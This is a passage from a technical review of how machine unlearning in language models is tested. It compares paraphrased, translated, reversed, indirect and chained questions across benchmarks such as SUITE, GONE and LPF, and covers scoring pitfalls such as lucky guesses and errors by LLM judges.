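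The results for PDU also conflict. It revealed more than a third of the reworded facts in Choi and colleagues' test, but appears to have forgotten them here. The two studies differed in forget-set size, prompts and scoring, and exact-match scoring can miss disclosures that a judge would notice. A good result on one set of paraphrases therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

### One claim in four formats

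Questions about the same subject can also require different kinds of answers. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with 438 claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. The papers came from a collection of training text for the OLMo models, so OLMo was probably trained on them.

GPT-5 wrote eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats. One claim was that training a language model on English job titles makes it better at ranking job skills in English but worse in other languages. The formats treat it as follows:

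- A true/false question states the claim, or a false version of it, and asks whether it is true.
- A multiple-choice question offers four possible effects of the training.
- A fill-in question leaves out the effect on other languages and, in the published example, offers two phrases for the gap.
- An assertion–reason question gives the claim and a possible explanation. The model must judge both and decide whether the second explains the first.

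The researchers kept the questions that OLMo could answer and divided them into two sets about the same claims. They made the model unlearn one set and tested it on both. If it had lost the claims themselves, its scores should have fallen on both sets.

The table shows the share of exactly correct answers before and after OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, unlearned the first set with GradDiff.

| Source of the claims | First set, used for unlearning (%) | Second set, same claims (%) |
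|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 |
| Medicine | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 |
| Retracted papers | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 |

Scores fell by 36 to 43 points on the first set but by only 1 to 6 on the second. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress surface patterns rather than the claims.

In some exceptions, forgetting did spread to other questions about the same claims, but scores also fell on material the models weren't meant to forget. When OLMo unlearned the second set of questions about retracted papers, its score on the first set fell from 87.9 to 54.9%, but its score on claims from related papers, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 87.3 to 68.3%. On medical claims, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that unlearned the first set with NPO and a retain term fell from 71.9 to 26.7% on that set and from 56.5 to 15.4% on the other. Its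 score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 64.8 to 47.3%.

A model can score on the second set by guessing or reasoning as well as by remembering claims. If the four formats were equally common and each assertion–reason question had four options, guessing would give about 37%. A model may also work out the answer without having read the paper. For example, someone who knows how language models learn could predict that training on English data alone would harm performance in other languages. Without a reference model, nobody can tell how much of the 88.2% in computer science comes from such reasoning.

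Another measure avoids part of this problem by comparing the unlearned model with the original. A higher score means more forgetting. The medical questions that OLMo had unlearned averaged 7.84, while other questions about the same claims averaged 0.36, so unlearning had barely changed whatever the model used to answer those other questions.

### Translation

Translating a question usually changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so it is the largest change of wording a tester can make. In their main language experiment, Skow and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on TOFU, each time in one of 27 languages. They then unlearned the forget set in that language, stopping once they had removed at least 95% of the gap to the reference model. This ensured that the methods had reached similar levels of forgetting in the original language before the models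 were tested in the others.

The researchers tested two changes separately. In one, they translated only the question, for example asking in French about a fact that the model learned in English and scoring the English answer. In the other, they translated both the question and the answer. The table gives the average removal, where 100% means that the model matches the reference model.

| Method | Same language (%) | Question translated (%) | Question and answer translated (%) |
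|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |

Translating only the question weakened forgetting only slightly on average. With SimNPO and RMU, forgetting carried over much less well when the answer was translated too. One reason may be that unlearning lowers the probability of a particular sequence of answer tokens, and a translated answer is a different sequence. But the Hindi experiment showed that changing only the question can also stop forgetting from carrying over.

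Removal also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. It reached at least 90% in only 30.0% of the other languages with SimNPO and 18.0% with RMU, compared with 71.1% with GradDiff. In the worst language for each model, an average of 49.2% of the acquired knowledge remained after SimNPO, 75.4% after RMU and 26.2% after GradDiff. GradDiff's average removal of 110.5% indicates that its apparent success comes partly from removing too much.

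Removal percentages do not show how much knowledge there was to remove. Fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the correct answers by an average of 0.47 when only the question was in another language, but by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. A third of 0.09 is 0.03, which is less than a tenth of 0.47, or 0.047. RMU may therefore leak no more probability with translated answers, where its result is poor, than with translated questions, where its result is good.

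Skow and colleagues left out cases in which the model had learned too little for removal to be measured meaningfully. When they translated both the question and the answer, only about half the cases remained, and only 30% for Llama. This filter is necessary because small models understand some languages very badly. The Llama model, for example, scored 25.2% on a four-option reading test in Somali, about the same as guessing.

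The languages in which the most knowledge remained also depended on the method. After RMU, Russian was the worst language for 27 of 70 models, followed by English with 10. After SimNPO, no language was worst for more than 5 models. A tester who adds only Russian would catch many of RMU's failures but few of SimNPO's. Most of the problem languages are scarce in training data, but Russian and Chinese are common, so testing only languages with little training text would also miss important cases.

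Skow and colleagues also found that the languages that gained the most probability from fine-tuning tended to lose the most during unlearning. The rank correlations between gain and loss were 0.86 to 0.99 when only the question was translated, and 0.35 to 0.90 when both the question and the answer were. Some of this correlation is automatic because gain and loss are both calculated from the probability after fine-tuning. A language's probability can also fall a great deal and still be higher than the reference model's.

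These results concern the probability of a fixed answer, but the problem also appears in the text models write. In another experiment, nine models each learned the TOFU facts in six languages and then unlearned them only in English. They still revealed the whole fact in 55.3% of their replies to forget-set questions. This is a harder case than the main experiment because the models had learned every fact directly in each language, rather than relying on transfer from English.

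## Questions about several attributes, reversed questions and indirect questions

A paraphrase or translation still names the same subject and asks for the same fact. A tester can also ask for several attributes at once, state the fact and ask for the subject, or describe the subject without naming it. Such questions often bring out facts that direct questions miss, but the results are harder to interpret because a model can sometimes infer the answer from other facts it has retained.

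### Several attributes in one question

A multi-attribute question can ask for several attributes of a subject, as in "Where and when was Ana Ruiz born, and what does she write?" It can also use several attributes to identify the subject, as in TOFU questions that ask for the full name of an author with a certain birthplace, date of birth and genre.

Asking for several attributes might bring out a suppressed fact because each part of the model's reply becomes context for the next. Suppose unlearning has cut the probability that the model gives Ruiz's genre to 0.05 when the question asks only for that. If the model answers a longer question by first giving her birthplace correctly, the probability could rise to 0.4 because the model is already describing her. Yoon and colleagues saw a similar effect when they supplied the beginning of an answer and the model continued with the forgotten name.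 But if the reply begins with a refusal or a false birthplace, the genre may not appear at all.

A question that identifies its subject by several attributes could draw out the name by combining weak associations. Suppose the odds that the model gives the right name are 1 to 1,000 without any clues, and each clue multiplies them by 10. One clue raises the odds to only 1 to 100, but three raise them to 1 to 1, a probability of one half. Language models may not combine clues this neatly, but an unlearning method that weakens each association could still leave them strong enough together to produce the name.

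Extra attributes can also make a question too easy. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) is a benchmark built from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between a subject and an object. In one example, the fact to forget is that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, and a test question is "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" A model with no information about the prize could still answer "Einstein", since relativity alone identifies him.

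The scoring rule can hide a partial leak. Suppose a question asks for four attributes and the model gives each one correctly in half of its replies, independently of the others. A judge that requires all four would count about 6% of replies (0.5⁴) as correct, while a judge that accepts any one would count about 94%. Scoring each attribute separately gives 50% for each and shows which ones leak, which is useful when only one, such as a home address, is sensitive.

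The benchmarks described below do not compare multi-attribute questions with single-attribute questions about the same facts, so they do not test the claim that multi-attribute questions bring out more remaining knowledge. The nearest evidence comes from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which includes questions about an attribute that several subjects share, such as two people's common country of citizenship. Forgetting was stronger on these questions than on direct ones in 13 of the 18 combinations of six unlearning methods and three models. This result does not support the idea that combining facts makes them easier to recover, but the questions combine several subjects rather than several attributes of one subject.

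### Three ways to ask about the Challenger

The direct question about the shuttle is "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" Peleg and colleagues also ask the reversed question, "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" Their indirect question is "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" The answer is still 73, but the model must first work out which disaster the question refers to.

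Their benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts for each topic, and the researchers checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has a direct, a reverse and an indirect question, and each question has 15 variants (ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so a method cannot pass by learning one model's style.

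The researchers ask the model the test questions both with and without other questions about the topic first. This gives about 90 attempts per fact, and they count a fact as known if any attempt reveals it.

To find out what direct questions miss, Peleg and colleagues built a reduced version of SUITE modelled on an earlier benchmark by Singh and colleagues, in which 18 of the 20 Challenger questions named the shuttle. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the 25 Challenger facts using only direct questions, though with 16 wordings per fact. The table shows the percentage of facts that each model then revealed.

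| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect questions | Reverse questions | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Each fact accounts for 4 percentage points, so differences of one or two facts mean little. The large differences are convincing, although they come from one topic and one small model. On direct questions, RMU appears to have removed all but one fact. But the model gave correct answers about 19 more facts when asked indirectly, and about all 25 when the questions were reversed.

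RMU seems to have trained the model to react to the shuttle's name. Peleg and colleagues found that the model malfunctioned whenever the capitalised word "Challenger" appeared, but not when "challenger" did. When they asked for the first letter that appears twice in "Challenger", it repeated the word "Answer". Reverse and indirect questions leave out the name, so they avoid the trigger. RMU also damaged facts about the shuttle that the model should have kept, such as the year of its first flight. The model's score on such questions fell from 44% to 0%, while most facts about the disaster remained available.

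With NPO, indirect questions revealed only three additional facts, but the model answered reverse questions correctly for 23 of the 25. This is expected because indirect questions have the same answer as direct ones, while reverse questions have a different answer. Unlearning with direct questions makes "73" less probable after a question about the disaster, but it doesn't train the model to avoid answering "Challenger".

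JensUn and GradDiff did much better on reverse questions, but both also fell to 0 on questions about the shuttle that didn't concern the disaster, and GradDiff's general knowledge score fell from 86% to 64%. Their resistance to reverse questions may therefore come partly from failing on anything related to the topic.

### What a reverse answer shows

One weakness of SUITE's reverse questions is that a model can answer them by recognising the topic, without being able to supply the fact. Before unlearning, the original Llama model named the right topic for all 25 Challenger facts, but it never gave two of those facts in answer to a direct or indirect question. Across all four topics, it gave 74 of the 100 facts in answer to direct or indirect questions. Adding reverse questions raised the total to 95, so for 21 facts the model could recognise the topic but not supply the detail. Ministral,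 another model with about 3 billion parameters, did the same for 28 facts.

Recognition is easier because the reverse questions about a topic mostly lead back to the same answer. "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" contains the number, so the model does not have to remember it. Only two space shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, have broken apart in flight, and only Challenger did so shortly after liftoff. The 92% figure for NPO therefore means that the model can still connect a description of the disaster with its name in nearly every case, not that it still knows 92% of the details.

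That connection can be sensitive in itself. If a question describes a medical history and the model names the patient, the person who asked for deletion has reason to complain, even if the model could not have listed the symptoms.

GONE tests reversal better in one respect, because its questions cover many subjects and its reversed questions do not all have the same answer. Dahal and colleagues took facts from the public databases Wikidata and ConceptNet and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write questions about them. They trained the unlearning methods on direct questions only, then tested with direct questions, paraphrases, reversed questions and chained questions that require two or three facts in a row. The table gives the ROUGE-L overlap between replies and correct answers for the Wikidata facts.

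| Question | Llama before | Llama after NPO | Mistral before | Mistral after NPO | Mistral after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.926 | 0.365 | 0.747 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Paraphrase | 0.894 | 0.405 | 0.743 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Reverse | 0.904 | 0.791 | 0.636 | 0.270 | 0.678 |
| Chained | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.418 | 0.002 | 0.222 |

Paraphrasing the questions made almost no difference, but reversing them did in all three cases. After NPO, the Llama model kept 39% of its original overlap on direct questions and 88% on reverse ones. Gradient ascent removed nearly all of the Mistral model's answers to direct questions but left its answers to reverse ones slightly better than before. Even NEDS, the method Dahal and colleagues propose, left an overlap of 0.275 on reverse questions for Llama, although it reduced the overlap on direct questions to zero.

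Chained questions gave less consistent results. After NPO, they brought out much more than direct questions on Llama but nothing on Mistral. After gradient ascent, Mistral kept about half of its original overlap on them. Mistral had also answered chained questions poorly before unlearning, so there was less to find.

### Chains of facts and other names

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, centred their evaluation on chains. They tried to remove all of a model's knowledge about a person, such as the novelist Stephen King, rather than single facts.

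Before unlearning, the researchers ask the model about the person and divide its reply into statements of the form (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). They then ask about new names that appear, following only a limited number at each step to keep the collection manageable. The collected statements show what this particular model can say about the person and the people and things connected to him.

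They use this map to generate questions that require different numbers of facts. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" requires one fact. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" requires two, because the model must identify the book from the character and then the author from the book. The table shows the percentage of questions that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly. ULD is the method introduced in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, and task vectors remove knowledge by subtracting the weight changes that training on it produces.

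| Model | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

With all 12 methods, the unlearned model answered a larger share of questions correctly as the chains grew longer, so the methods worked less well than single-fact questions suggested. The original model was less accurate on long chains, so the rise is even steeper relative to its scores, from 20% of its accuracy with one fact to 40% with three. The methods ranked much as they did on an earlier benchmark about the same people, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

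Replacing a name in the middle of a two-fact chain with an alias raised the average from 27.0% to 29.4%. The increase occurred with every method and was at most about five points. Prompting the model to solve the chain step by step made no difference on average.

The chained questions seem to detect knowledge that the short questions miss. The model retained 61.7% of facts one step away from the forgotten person, such as the link between *The Shining* and Jack Torrance, and answered 20.1% of direct questions about the person. If it used each fact separately to answer a two-fact chain, and the steps were independent, it would answer roughly 12% of the chains, less than half of the 27% that Shah and colleagues observed. Either the direct questions underestimate the knowledge the model retains, or it reaches the answer another way. For instance, it may have been trained on so many texts that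 mention Torrance and King together that it connects them without using the book's title.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a chain may leak the fact because it takes a different route through the model's layers than a short question does. They used PatchScopes, a technique that translates hidden states into words, to see where the model identifies each name. For the short question, it mostly identified the author in the middle layers. For the chain, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mainly disrupts the route used by short questions, a chain could still produce the answer. The researchers call this a candidate explanation, and to confirm it they would have to show that blocking the later route stops the leak.

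Results from Qian and colleagues make the general claim about chains less secure. Their three models include two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are larger than those in most unlearning experiments. They measured forgetting as

FQ = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, FQ is 0.75. The researchers compared direct questions with questions in six logical structures. For each structure, the table shows how many of the 18 combinations of method and model had weaker forgetting than on direct questions.

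| What the model must do | Weaker forgetting than on direct questions |
|---|---|
| Follow a chain of two facts | 10 |
| Recognise the subject under another name | 11 |
| Find what several subjects have in common | 5 |
| Rule out the other possibilities | 12 |
| Apply a general rule to a case | 12 |
| Reason back from a consequence that is false | 12 |

If the structure made no difference, weaker and stronger results should each appear about nine times. Chains and aliases come close to that, so they do not reliably reveal more. The pattern also depends on the method. With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, questions that require elimination were usually among the hardest to suppress. On the Llama model, NPO reached an FQ of 0.72 on direct questions but only 0.31 on elimination questions. RMU reached 0.22 on direct questions to the same model and 0.82 on questions with aliases. It did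 the opposite on SUITE, where leaving out the shuttle's name brought the facts back.

Some of these scores must reflect more than remaining knowledge. An unlearning method that shifts the model's attention away from important words had an FQ of −0.55 on questions that apply a general rule, meaning that the Llama model's accuracy on them rose by more than half. Unlearning cannot have taught the model those facts, so it must have changed something else, such as how the model approaches that kind of question. Elimination questions raise a similar doubt, because a model can answer some of them by reasoning about the alternatives.

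### Does the fact survive, or can the model infer it?

A model may answer a reversed or chained question correctly because it still retains the fact it was supposed to unlearn, or because it infers the answer from facts it was meant to keep. Researchers disagree about whether the second case is a failure of unlearning.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) develop this point furthest. Their study, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, shares its main title with Reisizadeh and colleagues' separate work on decoders. Wei and colleagues begin with the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. A model could lose this fact but retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Anyone who obtained those two facts could infer the lost one.

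To measure such leaks, the researchers took 200 facts that each model knew from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph based largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about possible connections between the subject and object of each fact, following paths of up to three steps. It had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to each proposed connection. They kept a connection if the model chose "Yes" and its uncertainty was at most 1 bit, using the entropy

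H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each of the three answers. H is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one answer, and 1 if it divides the probability equally between two.

They gave these connections to another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It rated how confidently one could infer the target fact from them, on a scale from 0 to 5. The final score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning. For example, a fall from 4 to 1 is a relative fall of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

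One target fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's uncertainty about this statement rose from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, so it counted as forgotten. But the model still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. o4-mini inferred from these statements that the firm had created the complex. The inference is plausible but uncertain, since a property company can own buildings by many architects.

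Counting such connections lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, and by more than 30% in over half. Wei and colleagues conclude that current evaluations overestimate unlearning. But many of the largest percentage drops come from methods that had barely worked. One score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. In the 12 combinations where unlearning scored at least 0.6 on the target facts alone, the drop was between 2% and 31%.

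The inference comes from o4-mini, not the unlearned model, so the scores show what a capable reader could work out from the model's statements. The model itself might never state the conclusion. Wei and colleagues told o4-mini to use only the connections supplied, and they found no outside knowledge in its explanations for 50 facts. Its ratings also correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. Still, o4-mini probably knew many of these facts from Wikipedia, and its explanations may not reveal everything that influenced its ratings.

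If the standard is a reference model, an inference of this kind does not count as residual knowledge, because the reference model would permit it too. A model trained on everything except statements that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place could still learn about the firm's connection with the property company and the company's ownership of the complex. o4-mini could then draw the same conclusion from that model's answers.

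This will not reassure someone who wants the information to be unrecoverable. Wei and colleagues define success by what a strong adversary can infer, and Shah and colleagues argue that users and regulators care whether protected content is accessible through any phrasing of the question. Qian and colleagues explain that "deep unlearning" requires that nobody can deduce the target from the facts the model keeps, while "faithful unlearning" requires removing the target and its close variants but preserving unrelated knowledge.

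The stronger aim can require a model to forget true and harmless facts. To hide that Mount Fuji is a volcano, unlearning would have to remove either the fact that it has a crater or the model's knowledge of craters. Breaking one link in every path to the target fact would be enough, but some target facts in Wei and colleagues' study had 50 to 100 supporting connections.

Their results show the same tension. On Llama, counting the connections reduced the score of one method, a close relative of GradDiff, only from 0.956 to 0.904, but the model gave its original answers to just 17.5% of neighbouring statements unrelated to the target. A version of NPO preserved 93.6% of those answers, but counting the connections reduced its score from 0.690 to 0.585.

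The dispute matters less for questions whose answers a model could not infer. For example, nobody can deduce from the date of the Challenger disaster that the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, so a model that answers "73" to the indirect question has almost certainly kept the number. RMU's rise from 4% to 80% on SUITE is therefore strong evidence that the facts survived, except any whose answers are easy to guess. Its 100% on reverse questions is weaker evidence that the details survived, because those questions supply them.

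A correct answer to the question about Jack Torrance is also fairly good evidence that unlearning failed. The model was meant to forget the link from the book to King, along with any direct link from Torrance to King. The only other explanation is a guess, which is possible if the question suggests horror novels, since King is the obvious author to name.

Correct answers to questions about a fact's consequences are weaker evidence that a model still knows the fact. Qian and colleagues describe a chain that starts from Louis Joseph's French citizenship and asks which continent he was a citizen of. A model can correctly answer "Europe" without knowing the country, either because the name sounds French or because Europe is a common answer. They mention a similar case in which a model could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent of his country. The model has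 kept something about him, though less than the fact it was supposed to forget.

Dahal and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by limiting which facts a model must keep. GONE tests retention only on facts at least four links away from the target in the knowledge graph, and excludes related types of fact. If the target is an award, for instance, the model may have to keep the winner's birthplace but not where the award was presented. A model can therefore pass both parts of the test without keeping facts that give the target away. But it still retains many facts outside the test, and may use those to answer a chained question correctly.

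A reference model could help show whether an unlearned model retained the target fact or inferred it from related facts. Researchers could invent a set of connected facts, train one model on all of them and then unlearn the target, and train a reference model on everything except the target. They would then ask both models the same reverse and chained questions. If the unlearned model answered no more of them correctly than the reference model, inference would be enough to explain its answers. Any additional correct answers would point to residual knowledge. Researchers cannot make this comparison with SUITE, GONE or the YAGO facts, because the models learned those facts during their original training.

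## When more questions find knowledge that is not there

A model can appear to know a forgotten fact without having kept it or inferred it from other facts. It may guess, the question may contain the answer, the LLM judge may misread the reply, or the test may teach the model something. These errors have a limited effect when researchers ask one question per fact and average the results, but a much larger one under worst-case scoring, where a single reply judged correct among many marks the fact as known.

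### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows nothing about a fact and picks at random among four options. It is wrong with probability 0.75 each time. If researchers ask five times and the guesses are independent, it is wrong every time with probability 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, so it has a 76% chance of being right at least once. More generally, if each reply has a probability g of counting as correct by accident, the probability of at least one accident in n independent replies is

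1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.

The table shows this for probe sets of three sizes. Singh and colleagues use 15 paraphrases of each question, and the SUITE benchmark tests each fact about 90 times.

| Accidental successes per reply | 5 replies | 15 replies | 90 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 53.7% | 99.0% |
| 25% | 76.3% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |

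Yes-or-no questions are worse, and TOFU has many of them. One asks whether Kalkidan Abera's books are available in other languages. But real models rarely guess independently from one wording to the next. A model that habitually says yes would get this question right in all 15 wordings, and would get a question whose answer is no wrong in all 15. Extra wordings then add few correct answers by chance, but even the first answer is not evidence of what the model knows.

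Singh and colleagues therefore wrote open questions for their own benchmark, LPF (Less Prominent Facts). It has 100 facts to forget from five historical topics, and the answers are mostly names, dates and places. A model is unlikely to guess that Bridget Bishop was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. Other answers are easier to guess, such as the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea for a question about which international agreement influenced Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit.

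The researchers asked the model each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three unrelated questions with their answers, which makes about 30 replies per fact. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had not unlearned anything, this raised the share of known facts by 31 points, to 76%. Much of the increase is probably knowledge that the single question had missed. But if the replies were independent, a model that was right by accident in 2.7% of them would produce an increase of the same size. No model would guess "Bridget Bishop" that often by chance, but one that remembered the decade of an event might guess the year that often.

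### The same questions for the reference model

Researchers can measure the effect of luck by asking the reference model every question in the probe set and scoring it by the same worst-case rule. Suppose the reference model answers 2% of single questions correctly, and an unlearned model gives at least one correct answer for 30% of the facts when asked 15 questions about each. With 15 independent tries per fact, the reference model would score 26% by the same rule, so comparing 30% with 2% would make the unlearning look much less successful than it was.

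A simple correction assumes that the unlearned model always reveals the facts it has kept and guesses the others as successfully as the reference model does. If k is the share of facts it has kept, and W_U and W_O are the worst-case scores of the unlearned model and the reference model, then

W_U = k + (1 − k) W_O, so k = (W_U − W_O) / (1 − W_O).

Here k is 0.04 / 0.74, or about 5%. The assumption fails for a model that has learned to refuse. Such a model guesses less often than the reference model, so its k will be too low and may be negative.

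Skow and colleagues trained a matching reference model for each of their 103 fine-tuned models. Their search for each unlearned model's worst language could raise false alarms, just as picking the best of many replies does. To limit this, they compared each fine-tuned model with its reference model in every language. They left out languages in which the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.10, or less than 0.05 above the reference model's.

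With these safeguards, the search found no eligible language in which the answers were more probable than in the reference model for 12 of 70 models after GradDiff. It found at least one for every model after SimNPO and RMU. The largest of many noisy measurements still tends to be too high, and a second reference model trained with a different random seed would show by how much.

Researchers rarely have a reference model for facts from a model's original training. One substitute is to score the same replies against a plausible false answer. If a model's replies to the Challenger questions contain "68 seconds" about as often as "73 seconds", the correct number is weak evidence that the model remembers the fact.

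After unlearning with JensUn, the Llama model revealed none of the 100 LPF facts in about 3,000 replies, so refusals and nonsense almost never pass as correct answers. This is weaker evidence about models that still give fluent false answers, because such models are the most likely to give a correct answer by chance.

### Paraphrases that change the question or contain the answer

Rewriting a question can change the fact it tests or give away the answer. "How long did the Challenger fly before it broke apart?" is a fair paraphrase of the question about seconds after liftoff. "How long was the Challenger's mission meant to last?" has a different answer, so a model that has kept the original fact will fail it and unlearning will look better than it is. "Did the Challenger break apart a little over 70 seconds after liftoff?" contains most of the answer, so a model that has lost the fact may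 still answer correctly, which makes unlearning look worse than it is.

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and often control quality through its instructions. Singh and colleagues told three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, to keep the meaning and add no new information. That instruction cannot guarantee that the paraphrases comply, particularly with models this small. The typology that Skow and colleagues use even has a category for paraphrases that add or remove information while roughly preserving the meaning. They also gave GPT-5.4 the correct answer when it wrote their paraphrases, which makes it easier for part of the answer to end up in a question.

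The unchanged wording, included as a control, gives a baseline for each paraphrase, but it cannot show why a paraphrase scores higher. The reference model can help explain the difference. If a paraphrase contains a clue, the correct answer should become more probable in the reference model too. If it becomes more probable only in the unlearned model, the paraphrase has probably elicited knowledge that the model kept.

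One experiment suggests that small clues may not inflate scores much. Singh and colleagues added the first few letters of the answer to their questions, such as "Per" for Perboewatan, the volcano that exploded at Krakatoa in 1883. Adding these questions to the probe set did not raise the worst-case score of the original model or of any of six unlearned models. But each model already had about 30 chances per fact, so a clue could matter more in a smaller probe set.

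Dahal and colleagues use stricter filters for GONE, their benchmark built from knowledge graphs. They check each question for ambiguity and reject any that contains the answer word for word. A check for exact words catches "73" but misses "one minute and thirteen seconds" or a description that makes the answer obvious.

They also keep only questions the model answered correctly before unlearning, so a question it could never answer does not count as forgotten. This filter would remove half of the reworded TOFU questions in Choi and colleagues' test.

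The filters affect some kinds of question more than others. GONE's plan calls for one direct question, two paraphrases, one reversed question and one three-step question per fact. The finished set has 180 direct questions in question-and-answer form, so it should also have 360 paraphrases, 180 reversed questions and 180 three-step questions. It has 305, 110 and 63. Some three-step questions may be missing because the knowledge graph had no suitable chain, but those that remain are probably the easier ones. A score on them is weak evidence about harder questions that the model might answer some of the time.

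Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly before unlearning can also make unlearning look more effective than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60. It gets about 15 of those right, so 55 questions are kept. If unlearning changes only the model's guesses, the model will still answer the 40 it knows but will get only about 4 of the other 15 right. Its score on the 55 questions falls from 100% to about 80%, although it has forgotten nothing. Requiring correct answers to several versions of each question before unlearning would remove most of the questions the model guessed correctly.

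The filter also discards questions that a model answers only after unlearning. Some of Qian and colleagues' results showed that such answers need not come from the forget set. But the model might have kept a fact that it previously failed to state when asked that way. Reporting these questions separately would preserve the evidence without mixing it into the main score.

Translation introduces its own errors. To check for them, Skow and colleagues translated the questions back into English, compared them with the originals, and used an automatic measure of translation quality. They excluded four languages from fine-tuning, including Fon and Dyula, that did unusually badly on at least two measures. A bad translation is more likely to make a question unanswerable than to reveal the answer, so it usually hides residual knowledge.

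### Mistakes by the judge

When an LLM judge wrongly labels a reply as disclosing the fact, the error has the same effect as a lucky guess. If this happens in 1% of replies, a forgotten fact has a 14% chance of being marked as known after 15 independent replies. At 2%, the chance is 26%. A judge's labels can therefore match human labels almost all the time and still distort a worst-case score.

Skow and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, with a person who did not see its verdicts, using 192 facts in 120 replies from models with 1 billion parameters. A second judge, GPT-5.4, had disagreed with the first on half of these replies but on only 8.8% of the full set, so the sample contains an unusual number of difficult cases.

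The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share one would expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Verdict | Agreement (%) | κ (95% interval) | Judge's rate minus person's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, partial or full disclosure of one fact | 81.8 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.77) | – |
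| Full leakage: the reply discloses every fact in the answer | 94.7 | 0.86 (0.69 to 0.98) | −4.1 |
| Any disclosure | 88.6 | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.87) | −11.4 |

The judge reported less disclosure than the person did, so its errors tended to make unlearning look better. The two disagreed on whether a reply disclosed anything in 11.4% of cases, and the judge's disclosure rate was 11.4 points lower. If both figures cover the same cases, nearly every disagreement was a disclosure that the judge missed. For full leakage, the same calculation gives a rough estimate that the judge reported leakage the person did not find in 0.6% of cases.

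A false-alarm rate of 0.6% per reply would still produce a false alarm for about 9% of facts after 15 independent replies. But the sample was so small that 0.6% is only about one case, so the true rate could be close to zero or several times higher. The check also relied on one person, who may have made mistakes.

The judge in Singh and colleagues' experiments had an easier task, because LPF answers are short and the verdict is only yes or no. The 96.7% unanimity in its human check measures agreement among the reviewers, so replacing the judge is a more useful test for worst-case scores. Using a newer Gemini model as the judge raised the original Llama model's score from 76 to 77% and the RMU model's from 12 to 13%, and left JensUn's at zero. Two other versions of the instructions did not change the original and RMU models' scores.

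The first judge counted 88 facts as forgotten after RMU. With 30 replies per fact, if the second judge had made independent false alarms in even 1% of replies, it would have marked about 23 of those facts as known. The score rose by only one fact, so false alarms seem to be rare on this benchmark. However, both judges are Gemini models and may share some mistakes.

Researchers can remove most of the remaining errors by having a person read the replies that decide the score. Under a worst-case rule, one genuine disclosure per fact is enough, so if the judge is usually right, a test of 100 facts requires little more than 100 readings. Requiring two disclosures instead of one would reduce the 14% in the earlier example to about 1%, but it would miss facts that the model reveals in response to only one wording. Human reading avoids this problem, though the reader cannot tell a remembered answer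 from a lucky guess.

### Knowledge supplied by the test

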